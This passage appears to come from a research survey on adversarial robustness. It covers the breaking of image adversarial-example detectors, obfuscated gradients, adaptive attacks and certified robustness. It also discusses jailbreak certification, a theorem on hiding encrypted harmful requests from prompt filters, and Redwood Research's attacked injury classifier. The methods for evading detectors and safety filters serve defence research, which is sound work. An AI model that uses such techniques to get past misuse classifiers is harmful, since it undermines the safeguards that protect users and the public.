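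In the limited-knowledge test, 90% of the adversarial digits made on one network also fooled a second network that Carlini and Wagner had trained on different data. Making the changes to the digits 15% larger raised the share to 98%. The images probably transferred because they already had to fool the first network whichever of its neurons were off. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken, and they thought randomness was the most promising direction for future research.

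### Results for all ten

The table gives results from the published paper, with changes measured as average L₂ distances. Without a detector, the average change was 2.05 on the digits and 0.169 on the photographs.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label | Caught 98.5% on digits; on photographs, catching 70% meant 40% false positives | Always evaded; change of 2.26 on digits |
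| Separate network | Caught 98% on digits; same weakness on photographs | Always evaded; change of 2.31 on digits |
| Network on inner layers | Caught 81% on photographs, with 28% false positives | Evaded; change of 0.227 on photographs |
| Last principal components | Worked on digits, not on photographs | Evaded by changing only earlier components |
| First principal components only | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
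| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on digits with 37% false positives, and 56% on photographs with 40% | No test needed |
| Batch comparison | Missed batches of 100 digits and 10,000 photographs | No test needed |
| Density | Worked on digits; 80% of adversarial photographs looked more typical than the originals | Evaded; change of 3.81 on digits |
| Dropout | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Evaded 98% of the time; change of 3.68 on digits and 1.1 on photographs |
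| Blurring | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Evaded with no larger change |

Several detectors worked on digits but not on photographs, and Carlini and Wagner found out why in one case. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels along the border are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components describe mainly these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. Common attacks changed the border slightly, which made the altered images easy to recognise. This probably also explains a figure in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, where every digit altered by the fast gradient sign method was more than 10 billion standard deviations from normal. Their detector relied on a quirk of the digit collection, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the last components unchanged.

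Using only the first principal components seemed to help because the baseline was weak. A simple network that kept 25 components was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network with all 784, but a convolutional network, the usual design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool than either. Carlini and Wagner added the same reduction to a convolutional network, and it made no difference.

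A few of the results are less certain than they look in the table. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten defences because the code was not available. They found the inner-layer network hard to train, so its 28% false positive rate may partly reflect their version of it. They also trained it without the hardening that Metzen and colleagues had proposed. Even so, the hardened detector's accuracy of just over 70%, where guessing scores 50%, is poor protection. If its errors fell equally on both kinds of image, it would reject almost 30% of ordinary images.

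Carlini and Wagner also seem to have misread Li and Li's chain of classifiers. They describe it as rejecting an image if any stage flags it, and report that it rejected 92% of ordinary digits. Li and Li describe a chain that passes an image as soon as one stage accepts it, which should reduce false positives. The first-stage figures in the table don't depend on how the stages are combined, and they are already bad.

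### Why the two sides need different error rates

A detector with a false positive rate of 28% would reject 280,000 of every million ordinary images, which would make it useless even if nobody tried to evade it. Carlini and Wagner discuss error rates in their first preprint, from May 2017, in a passage missing from the published paper. They aimed for attacks that left a detector no better than guessing, so that it would catch half of the adversarial images only by rejecting half of the ordinary ones. They wrote that in practice a defender would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%, while an attacker might be content to succeed much less than half the time.

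The defender needs a very low false positive rate because attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches every adversarial image but also flags 1% of the normal ones. In a million images, it raises 100 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

Overall accuracy does not show this difference. On a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false positives is 60% accurate. A detector that catches every attack but rejects 80% of ordinary images is also 60% accurate, though only the first detector could be useful.

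Feinman and colleagues instead reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Their density and dropout measures together reached 92.6% on the digits. This figure covers every threshold, including many that would produce far too many false positives. If the scores for both kinds of image followed bell curves of equal width, an area of 92.6% would mean catching only about 39% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

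### How to test a defence

The published paper ends with five recommendations for people who propose defences:

- Test against the strongest known attacks. Weak ones are acceptable as a first check.
- Show that an attacker who knows the defence cannot evade it. For a detector, this means building one function that covers both systems and running a strong iterative attack on it.
- Report the true positive rate, which is the share of attacks caught, along with the false positive rate. To allow comparisons, give at least the share caught at a false positive rate of 1%.
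- Test on more than handwritten digits.
- Publish the code.

Carlini and Wagner admitted that many of their recommendations might seem obvious, but wrote that most of the papers they examined had followed none of them. Grosse and colleagues later added a footnote to their paper acknowledging that optimisation-based attacks could defeat their approach, though these attacks require more computation.

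Researchers kept proposing detectors, and some still reported the same kind of score. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) extended the inner-layer approach by attaching a detector to every intermediate layer, and reported average accuracies of 92.74% and 90.53% on two image datasets across four popular attacks. Such an average merges the two error rates and is little evidence of how well the new detector handles attacks designed for it. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes how to evade a later statistical detector, then proposes a small neural network as a better one. Carlini and Wagner had found that detectors made from extra neural networks were the least effective kind.

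### How far the comparison with misuse classifiers goes

An attacker can fool a misuse classifier too, and the same pattern later appeared in text filters for language models. Like the attacks on detectors, a jailbreak must meet two conditions. It must get past the classifier, and the language model must still give a useful answer. Adding the classifier makes the attacker's search harder, but how much harder depends on how often the two conditions conflict.

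The image detectors had a harder task than misuse classifiers in one respect. They looked for signs of tampering, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. A misuse classifier looks for dangerous content, which attackers can disguise but cannot remove from the answer without losing what they wanted. This is a reason to expect output classifiers to do better than these ten detectors did.

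Image attackers also had to keep the picture looking the same, and on the digits, the two most resistant detectors forced changes that people might begin to notice. Attackers on a language model have no such limit on their prompts. Malware, which Grosse and colleagues included in their tests, is a closer parallel because a modified malicious program can look completely different as long as it still does its damage.

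The perfect-knowledge attacks on images relied on gradients, which an outside user of a hosted language model cannot compute, so the model's defender has an advantage. Metzen and colleagues noted that a detector's output normally stays inside the system, whereas users often see the image classifier's output. A misuse classifier's output is less private, since users notice when it blocks them. An attacker who knows how the developer trained the misuse classifier could also build a substitute, although collecting similar training data would be harder than splitting a public set of photographs in half.

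Finally, Carlini and Wagner could run their searches on their own computers for as long as they liked, without penalty for failed attempts. A company that hosts a language model can record blocked requests and suspend the account that sent them. It can also examine many requests from one account together, which resembles Grosse and colleagues' batch comparison. That test failed on images because it compared raw pixels, which the attack changed only slightly. A long series of questions about making a weapon may be easier to recognise, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts.

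## Image defences of 2018 to 2020: when authors tested their own work

After 2017, researchers increasingly attacked their own image defences before publishing them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Outside researchers kept breaking the defences anyway. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published defences that later work found ineffective.

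### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defence papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that comes from the defence's own design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits on pixel changes that each paper had set.

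Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains an operation with no slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, and raising it to 0.71 flips one digit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran images through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. These gradients are slightly wrong, but following them for many steps still leads to adversarial examples. The inventors had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs when an attacker could change each pixel by about 8/255, and the new attack reduced that to 0%.

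Stochastic gradients come from defences that use chance, such as resizing each image by a random amount and adding a random border. A gradient calculated for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws. The inventors of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many more draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

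Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each result into the next pass. The gradient shrinks or grows at every pass until it is useless. PixelDefend, which repaints an image to look more typical before classifying it, has this problem. An attacker can get around this by searching over different variables or by again using a smooth substitute. The substitute cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, the defence that fell only partly, cleans handwritten digits in a similar way, and the attack succeeded on 45% of them. Athalye and colleagues argue that even this resistance was accidental. They found adversarial digits that a perfect version of the cleaning step would leave unchanged, but the real version is imprecise and sometimes removes their adversarial effect.

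An attacker with more information, more steps or more freedom should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues therefore list five results that should make a tester suspect the gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
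- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none.
- Raising the limit on the size of the change does not raise the success rate.

The thermometer paper already showed one of these signs. The strongest version of that defence kept 80% accuracy under the inventors' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images made using a different network. A defence that shows none of the listed signs is not necessarily sound, since Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

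### Thirteen defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. Almost all the papers included an adaptive attack, and every inventor supplied source code. All thirteen defences were much weaker than reported. Most protected no better than an ordinary network, though a few kept some protection. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the inventors before publishing. Twelve groups confirmed the results, and the thirteenth did not reply.

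One of the thirteen was a detector from Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*. It adds random noise to an image and watches the lead of the predicted label, meaning the gap between its logit and a rival label's logit. Roth and colleagues expected noise to partly undo an attacker's changes and push the scores back towards the true label. The detector therefore measures

drop = lead on the image − average lead on noisy copies of it

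and flags the image if the drop for any rival exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of adversarial images with a false positive rate below 1%. Roth and colleagues wrote that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

They had tested such an adversary, using an attack that averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The detector's catch rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives. More than a quarter of the attack images already got through, which is hard to reconcile with the word "cannot", but the detector still seemed useful.

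Tramèr and colleagues worked out why the attack had not done better. An ordinary photograph might have a lead of 5 that noise reduces to 4.8, a drop of 0.2. The usual iterative attack keeps raising the wrong label's score, so it may reach a lead of 20 that noise cuts to 12, a drop of 8. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stops just after the label switches. Its lead may be only 0.1, which noise may turn into −4, a drop of 4.1. The detector would catch both attacked images. Averaging over noise made the wrong label more resistant to noise, but the attack still produced an abnormally large lead.

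A successful attack therefore needed an image with an ordinary lead and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues picked a normal photograph xₜ from another class and changed the attacked image x′ until its logits matched, by minimising

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²

The classifier mislabelled every image, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the detector that needed more computation, with ten sources of noise, caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none, although no pixel had changed by more than 8/255. *Are Odds Really Odd?* had independently described a very similar attack in 2019.

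### Why the inventors' own tests failed

Roth and colleagues took averaging over noise from Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on the dropout detector. The choice was sensible, but their detector also measured confidence, which the borrowed attack did not control. Tramèr and colleagues found that the inventors in many of the papers had likewise reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required.

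Other authors tested their defences with attacks that pursued the wrong goal. One defence gave each label its own detector and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted label was not confident, so an attacker had to fool only that one detector. The inventors' attack tried to raise the scores of all the detectors except the true label's, which wasted much of its small allowance of pixel changes. Tramèr and colleagues had thought this defence would survive, because its inventors "seemed to have done everything right". When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one label at a time, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

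Some failures were more mundane. One defence deliberately made the gradient jump about, but its inventors had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and had not tried attacks that estimate the gradient from the network's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random changes to the image, and the accuracy of the defence's strongest version fell from 50% to 0.16%. Another group tested its defence with an attack that combined four goals into one complicated loss, using its own attack program, which lacked a standard step. A simpler attack beat that defence every time on CIFAR-10 without being detected.

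Tramèr and colleagues built their attacks using only published methods, and the attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' inventors had tried. They suspect that the inventors missed these attacks partly because earlier attack papers described the final attack but not how the researchers had found it or what they had tried first. Incentives probably mattered too, since an inventor whose attack fails has a result to publish, while an outsider has a reason to keep trying.

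Tramèr and colleagues also warn against turning their attacks into a standard test. They argue that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. A fixed set of attacks, each adapted to an earlier defence, is therefore a static test for a new one.

They also said that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Later results have weakened that claim. In the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*, AI agents running on models from 2025 and earlier together broke 37% of a set of real image defences. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help designed white-box attacks on language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It proposes such automated research as the minimum test for any new defence.

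### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defences from 2018 did not depend on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their inventors' claims. Both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. The stronger of the two came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They looked for network parameters θ that solve

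minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

Here L is the loss on an image x with correct label y, and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum trains the network to withstand it. This formula minimises the worst-case loss instead of the average-case loss used in ordinary training.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This attack repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and moves the image back inside the allowed set whenever it leaves. To test whether the attack came close to the true maximum, they started it from 100,000 random points for several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They inferred that other attacks using gradients would be unlikely to do much better, though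 a rare image with a much higher loss could still exist.

Their network kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried, and more than 89% on handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% on CIFAR-10 a year later. Random guessing would score 10%, so the defence does help, but the network still misclassifies more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

Static tests ranked the defences in the wrong order. Roth and colleagues compared their detector, which can also correct labels, with an adversarially trained network of the same design. Under the standard attack, the system with the detector labelled 92.7% of images correctly, compared with 55.2% for the adversarially trained network. Under attacks designed for each defence, the detector caught none of the adversarial images, while the adversarially trained network kept most of its accuracy.

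Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used to generate its training examples. *Thermometer Encoding* combined its encoding with adversarial training, but used a weak attack. Against Athalye and colleagues' stronger attack, the combined defence kept 30% accuracy, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

The method also has three drawbacks. In Roth and colleagues' measurements, it lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 96.2% to 87.3%. A network trained against one kind of change gets limited protection from other kinds, and Athalye and colleagues noted that the method was hard to apply to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but all three drawbacks remain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tried adversarial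 training on a text classifier, where people had to supply many of the attacks.

### Certified robustness

An adversarially trained network might still fall to an attack nobody has thought of. Certified robustness would remove that doubt, because it is a proof that no change within a stated distance of an input can alter the classifier's answer. Athalye and colleagues therefore left two certified defences out of their study.

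Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate for large networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The vote can therefore change only a little. In the simplest form of the guarantee, the label is safe within a straight-line distance of

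R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2, so no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. The system has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence.

Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet images against changes within a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a standard ImageNet input, a change of that size alters each value by about a third of one brightness step, compared with the eight steps that image researchers often allow. For the other 51%, the classifier was either wrong or had no guarantee at that distance.

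A certificate of this kind needs a way to measure the distance between inputs, and prompts have no suitable measure because a jailbreak can be any text. Rando and colleagues add that even for images, resisting small changes was necessary for security but never sufficient. They see little hope of equally principled defences for language models while nobody can state the attacker's limits or define harm formally.

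Some researchers have certified prompts by counting edits. SmoothLLM, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, makes randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee assumes that the jailbreak stops working once a certain number of characters change. That is plausible for the gibberish that automated attacks produce, but much less so for a fluent request, which usually still works with a few typos. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* assumes only that the jailbreak probably stops working.

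Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, divide the prompt into a fixed part and a part the attacker may alter. Their guarantee covers every version with up to a set number of altered units of text. On the open model Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. But an attacker who rewrites the whole request can change nearly every unit while keeping the meaning, and the guarantee doesn't cover the new prompt.

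### Can a filter weaker than the model catch every harmful prompt?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result in the opposite direction. For some language models, they show, no fast prompt filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones, however well its developer trains it. The theorem depends on four conditions:

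- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that their maker can create quickly but that anyone else needs a long, fixed amount of computation to solve.
- The filter runs much faster than the language model it guards.
- Innocent prompts are highly varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- The language model is one that Ball and colleagues construct for the purpose.

Their puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number r repeatedly, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times and gets 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and this exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of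 digits long, nobody knows how to find the shortcut from n alone or to speed up the squaring by using many computers at once. Cryptographers believe that neither is possible, but they have not proved it.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key, and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt. The prompt comes from a program that normally uses random bits to vary what it writes. The attacker replaces those bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which also look random, so the prompt reads like any other the program might write. The specially built model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter can recover the bits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the key it can't tell the bits from real randomness. On almost all innocent prompts, the special model behaves exactly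 like an ordinary one, so routine testing would not expose it.

Ball and colleagues also show that even a filter with more computing time than the model fails if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model publishes a key for encrypting messages to it. These results need only standard assumptions about encryption.

Nobody deploys a language model built to decode hidden requests, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The analogy supports caution, but it does not show that any existing model has the weakness. The theorem rules out a general method for making a reliable prompt filter that uses little compute for every possible model. It does not establish how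 often a particular filter fails on a particular model. A milder form of the same gap does seem realistic, since a large model may understand an unusually phrased request that a small classifier cannot follow.

Developers can also avoid some of the theorem's conditions. One way is to use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would need to make such a filter safe too, and could then use it in place of the original model. This objection is weaker when the developer trusts the model and worries mainly about its users, because a second copy of the model could do the checking, though this would take more compute. The theorem covers only filters that take just the prompt as input, so another way is to use a probe like Anthropic's, which reads the model's internal activations and might detect the request after the model has decoded it.

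A third way is to check the answer, which is openly harmful in this construction. Ball and colleagues' separate theorem about output filters concerns a different danger, a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The harm lies in a message locked behind a puzzle too long for an ordinary user to solve either. Ball and colleagues have in mind answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, and they accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Someone who asks for weapons instructions needs an answer they can read, so a classifier can usually read it too, unless the user and the model have a code that the classifier cannot break.

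## Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood Research tried to build a text filter that would almost never fail. Redwood used adversarial training, which had given image classifiers partial protection, and paid contractors to write many of the attacks. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 harmful sentences in ordinary text, but contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to write a sentence that got past it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) presents the project as practice for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

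### The task and the labelled data

The classifier screened the output of a language model that continued stories. Given three sentences, the model generated a fourth, which the classifier was meant to block if it introduced an injury. After a block, the system drew another sentence, up to 100 times. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them and a small model can learn to detect most of them.

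A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted.

The stories came from a large archive of fan fiction. Only about 2.4% of ordinary continuations contained an injury, so the researchers used simple rules to find likely examples, such as searching for the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. This gave them 166,210 training snippets, each with three sentences of story and a continuation. About 10% of the snippets were injurious. Contractors, hired mainly through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Surge, marked each snippet "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers treated "unsure" as "yes" in training to make the classifier cautious.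 They used DeBERTa V3, a 304-million-parameter model, which was small even in 2022.

### A threshold of about 0.2%

The classifier gave each continuation a score from 0 to 100%, and the system blocked anything above roughly 0.2%. At that threshold, it blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. In normal use, it rejected 50–60% of the model's proposed continuations, because it had to generate many more for a violent scene than for a calm one.

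Ziegler and colleagues could accept so many false positives because the model wrote another sentence whenever the classifier rejected one. They still had to check that filtering did not make the writing duller or less coherent. Contractors compared continuations from the filtered system and the unfiltered model and picked the better of each pair, with a tie counting as half a win for each. A 50% win rate for the filtered system would mean that filtering had not reduced quality. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%.

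Redwood then confirmed its choice of threshold on 5,000 new prompts, counting a loss whenever the filter rejected all 100 attempts. The system won 49.3% of comparisons when it used the original classifier and 49.4% when it used the final one, so the strict threshold barely reduced output quality.

A misuse classifier can rarely use such a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 25%, one in four people who asked a harmless chemistry question would get no answer. Cunningham and colleagues allowed their classifiers to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to the strict threshold, and say that others would need to test whether it works outside story writing.

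### Three rounds of attack

The first attackers were contractors working by hand. They typed a story and a continuation into a web page and saw the classifier's score. They could submit the text if the score was below 5% and they believed it described an injury. This round added 1,492 snippets to the training data. Other contractors then labelled the snippets and judged only 46% to be injurious, so many were not classifier failures.

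Next, the researchers used the language model GPT-3 to automatically reword the examples the contractors had found, changing names and details but keeping the events. They kept only versions that the classifier accepted, until they had 5–10 for each original. This produced 12,514 snippets, but only 21% described an injury, probably because rewording often removed it.

For the last round, the contractors had a program that used the classifier's gradients to highlight the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the program listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score most. In one recorded attack on a partly trained classifier, 23 minutes of edits lowered a snippet's score from 67% to 0.2%. This round added 4,904 snippets, 62% of them injurious.

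After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. They removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so that later classifiers could not do better just from having more examples. Partway through both contractor rounds, they replaced the classifier under attack with one trained on some of that round's adversarial snippets, which pushed the contractors to look for new weaknesses.

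Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had already improved a text classifier this way in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They asked people to write offensive messages that the classifier would miss, then retrained it on them. These messages contained less profanity than those in existing datasets and relied more on figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world. Redwood's contractors similarly moved from describing injuries openly to hinting at them.

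### Misses on ordinary text and minutes per failure

To measure the miss rates of the original and final classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new snippets of ordinary text, without searching for violent ones, and had at least two people label each. To measure resistance to attack, they collected 14 days of data from contractors who used the software to try to beat both classifiers. Each contractor worked on a randomly assigned classifier each day, without knowing which, and had to get below the strict threshold instead of 5%. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the software.

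| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious continuations missed, ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Estimated injuries in the system's final output | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Minutes per failure, by hand (95% interval) | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Minutes per failure, with software (95% interval) | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

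The third row needs a correction that the first does not. Suppose the classifier accepts only one in ten continuations of a violent scene. The working system keeps drawing continuations until the classifier accepts one, so that scene appears in the output as often as any other. A test that draws one continuation per scene would include that scene among the accepted results only a tenth as often. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each accepted continuation by one divided by its scene's acceptance rate, which they estimated from 100 further draws. They warn that the result is uncertain because a single undiscovered miss in a heavily weighted scene could raise it substantially.

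The average time per successful attack is the total time contractors spent divided by the number of successful attacks. It matches the expected time to first failure if failures turn up at a steady rate. But a contractor who finds one trick and reuses it lowers the average without finding the first failure any sooner, and many contractors did reuse simple tactics.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this measure before Redwood did, timing people as they looked for errors in models that judge whether one statement follows from another. The average time per verified error rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second, where the model was stronger. It fell to 284 in the third, although the model had received still more training, because the researchers had added other kinds of text. The measure therefore depends on the material as well as the model. Redwood's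 experiment was an early use of the measure on a safety filter, and UK government testers later reported times for deployed safeguards.

### Why one measure moved and the other did not

Adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure but did not measurably change the miss rate on ordinary text, partly because the test of ordinary text was too small to show a difference. With two misses in 2,447, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a threefold improvement could have gone unnoticed. Some of the misses were also debatable. The researchers considered one of the original classifier's two misses a clear injury, but both of the final classifier's misses indirect or ambiguous.

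A larger test might still have shown little change, because the two measures cover different text. The miss rate is measured on sentences a language model is likely to write after ordinary fan fiction, while contractors could write anything, including odd word combinations that would almost never occur in a random sample. Training on those combinations can make the classifier harder to fool with them without affecting the rare misses in ordinary prose.

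Redwood estimated that finding one of the original classifier's failures by labelling random continuations would take about 30,000 labels and cost $10,000. A contractor with the software could produce one for about $8, less than a thousandth of that cost. The miss rate was a fair measure of how the classifier would perform if nobody attacked it, but it didn't measure how cheaply an attacker could make it fail.

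Doubling the time raises that $8 to only about $16. If contractors find failures at a steady rate, one using the software has a 99% chance of finding a failure within an hour against the original classifier and a 90% chance against the final one. In eight hours, the contractor would find about 37 failures in the original classifier and 18 in the final one.

The contractors' times don't measure how long an outsider would need to make the whole system describe an injury. The contractors saw the classifier's exact score after every edit, and their software used its internals. They could also write the continuation themselves, whereas a user would control only the opening and would need the language model to write the rest. But the contractors were not experts, and someone more skilled might have worked faster or found worse failures.

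### Which failures counted

The average also counts a faint hint of an old injury the same as a plain description of a death. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted. Attacks on the later classifiers seemed somewhat milder. The worst sampled attack on the original classifier made clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died.

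The instructions to contractors may explain this, though it looked like a further benefit of adversarial training. Redwood had asked them to push the score as low as they could while keeping the text injurious, which rewarded borderline cases. A mix-up with the labelling company made this worse by leaving labellers of the final test attacks without an "unsure" option, so they marked many doubtful snippets "yes".

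The researchers could produce worse failures themselves. Using the same software, one of them took about an hour to write a snippet that the classifier accepted even though a character unambiguously died. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the failures found depend heavily on who looks for them.

### Redwood's correction

In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler reassessed the project under his username in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He wrote that the tone of Redwood's original blog post had been "too positive" and added, "We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished." The team had aimed for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury. But failures still appeared in random samples, adversarial training had not reduced their rate, and extreme failures remained. After the team published the paper, one member needed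 only about 40 minutes to write another sudden, explicit death, which the classifier scored at 0.10%.

The team suspected that much of the doubling in attack times came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of its attackers' methods, such as the odd phrasing that word replacement leaves behind, instead of learning to recognise injuries. Attacks by hand also took longer, which is some evidence against this because those attackers didn't use the software. But this evidence is inconclusive, since the training data included handwritten attacks too.

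Another follow-up result supports the suspicion. With the threshold at 50% instead of about 0.2%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of software-assisted attacks harmless, although most attacks of this kind were injurious. Adversarial training had raised the scores of such text enough to cross the strict threshold, but the classifier still rated nearly all of it as more likely harmless than not. The team thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The paper had predicted that a larger model would do substantially better but leave "qualitatively the same situation", since even the best models of the time misunderstood many things that people understand.

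A reader, Quintin Pope, tried the exploding-eyes death from the post on GPT-3, which answered incorrectly when asked directly but correctly when prompted to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that success on this example was unsurprising, because the attacker had built it against a different model. He thought the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model. Pope accepted that this remained to be tested, but thought it notable that step-by-step reasoning corrected an error GPT-3 otherwise made.

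According to dmz, a better attempt would have paid contractors for the most extreme failures instead of the lowest scores, and trained the classifier on those failures. Redwood would also have retrained the classifier after each of many small batches of attacks, instead of only once during the software-assisted round. Familiar tricks would then have stopped working sooner, and contractors would have had to search more widely.

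The last change the team would have made was to the task itself. The classifier could fail just because it didn't recognize that a sentence implied an injury, and a bigger model would fix some of those failures without teaching anyone much about making AI systems safe. The team would have counted only vividly described injuries, and trained the story model to avoid them instead of filtering its output. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, so a failure would show that the model was capable enough to avoid it.

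The team thought its own choices might explain the weak result, so it did not treat the project as proof that adversarial training cannot work. It moved to simpler tasks where a program could check every answer, so that it could run many more rounds of attack and retraining than it could with human contractors.

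## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under three kinds of test

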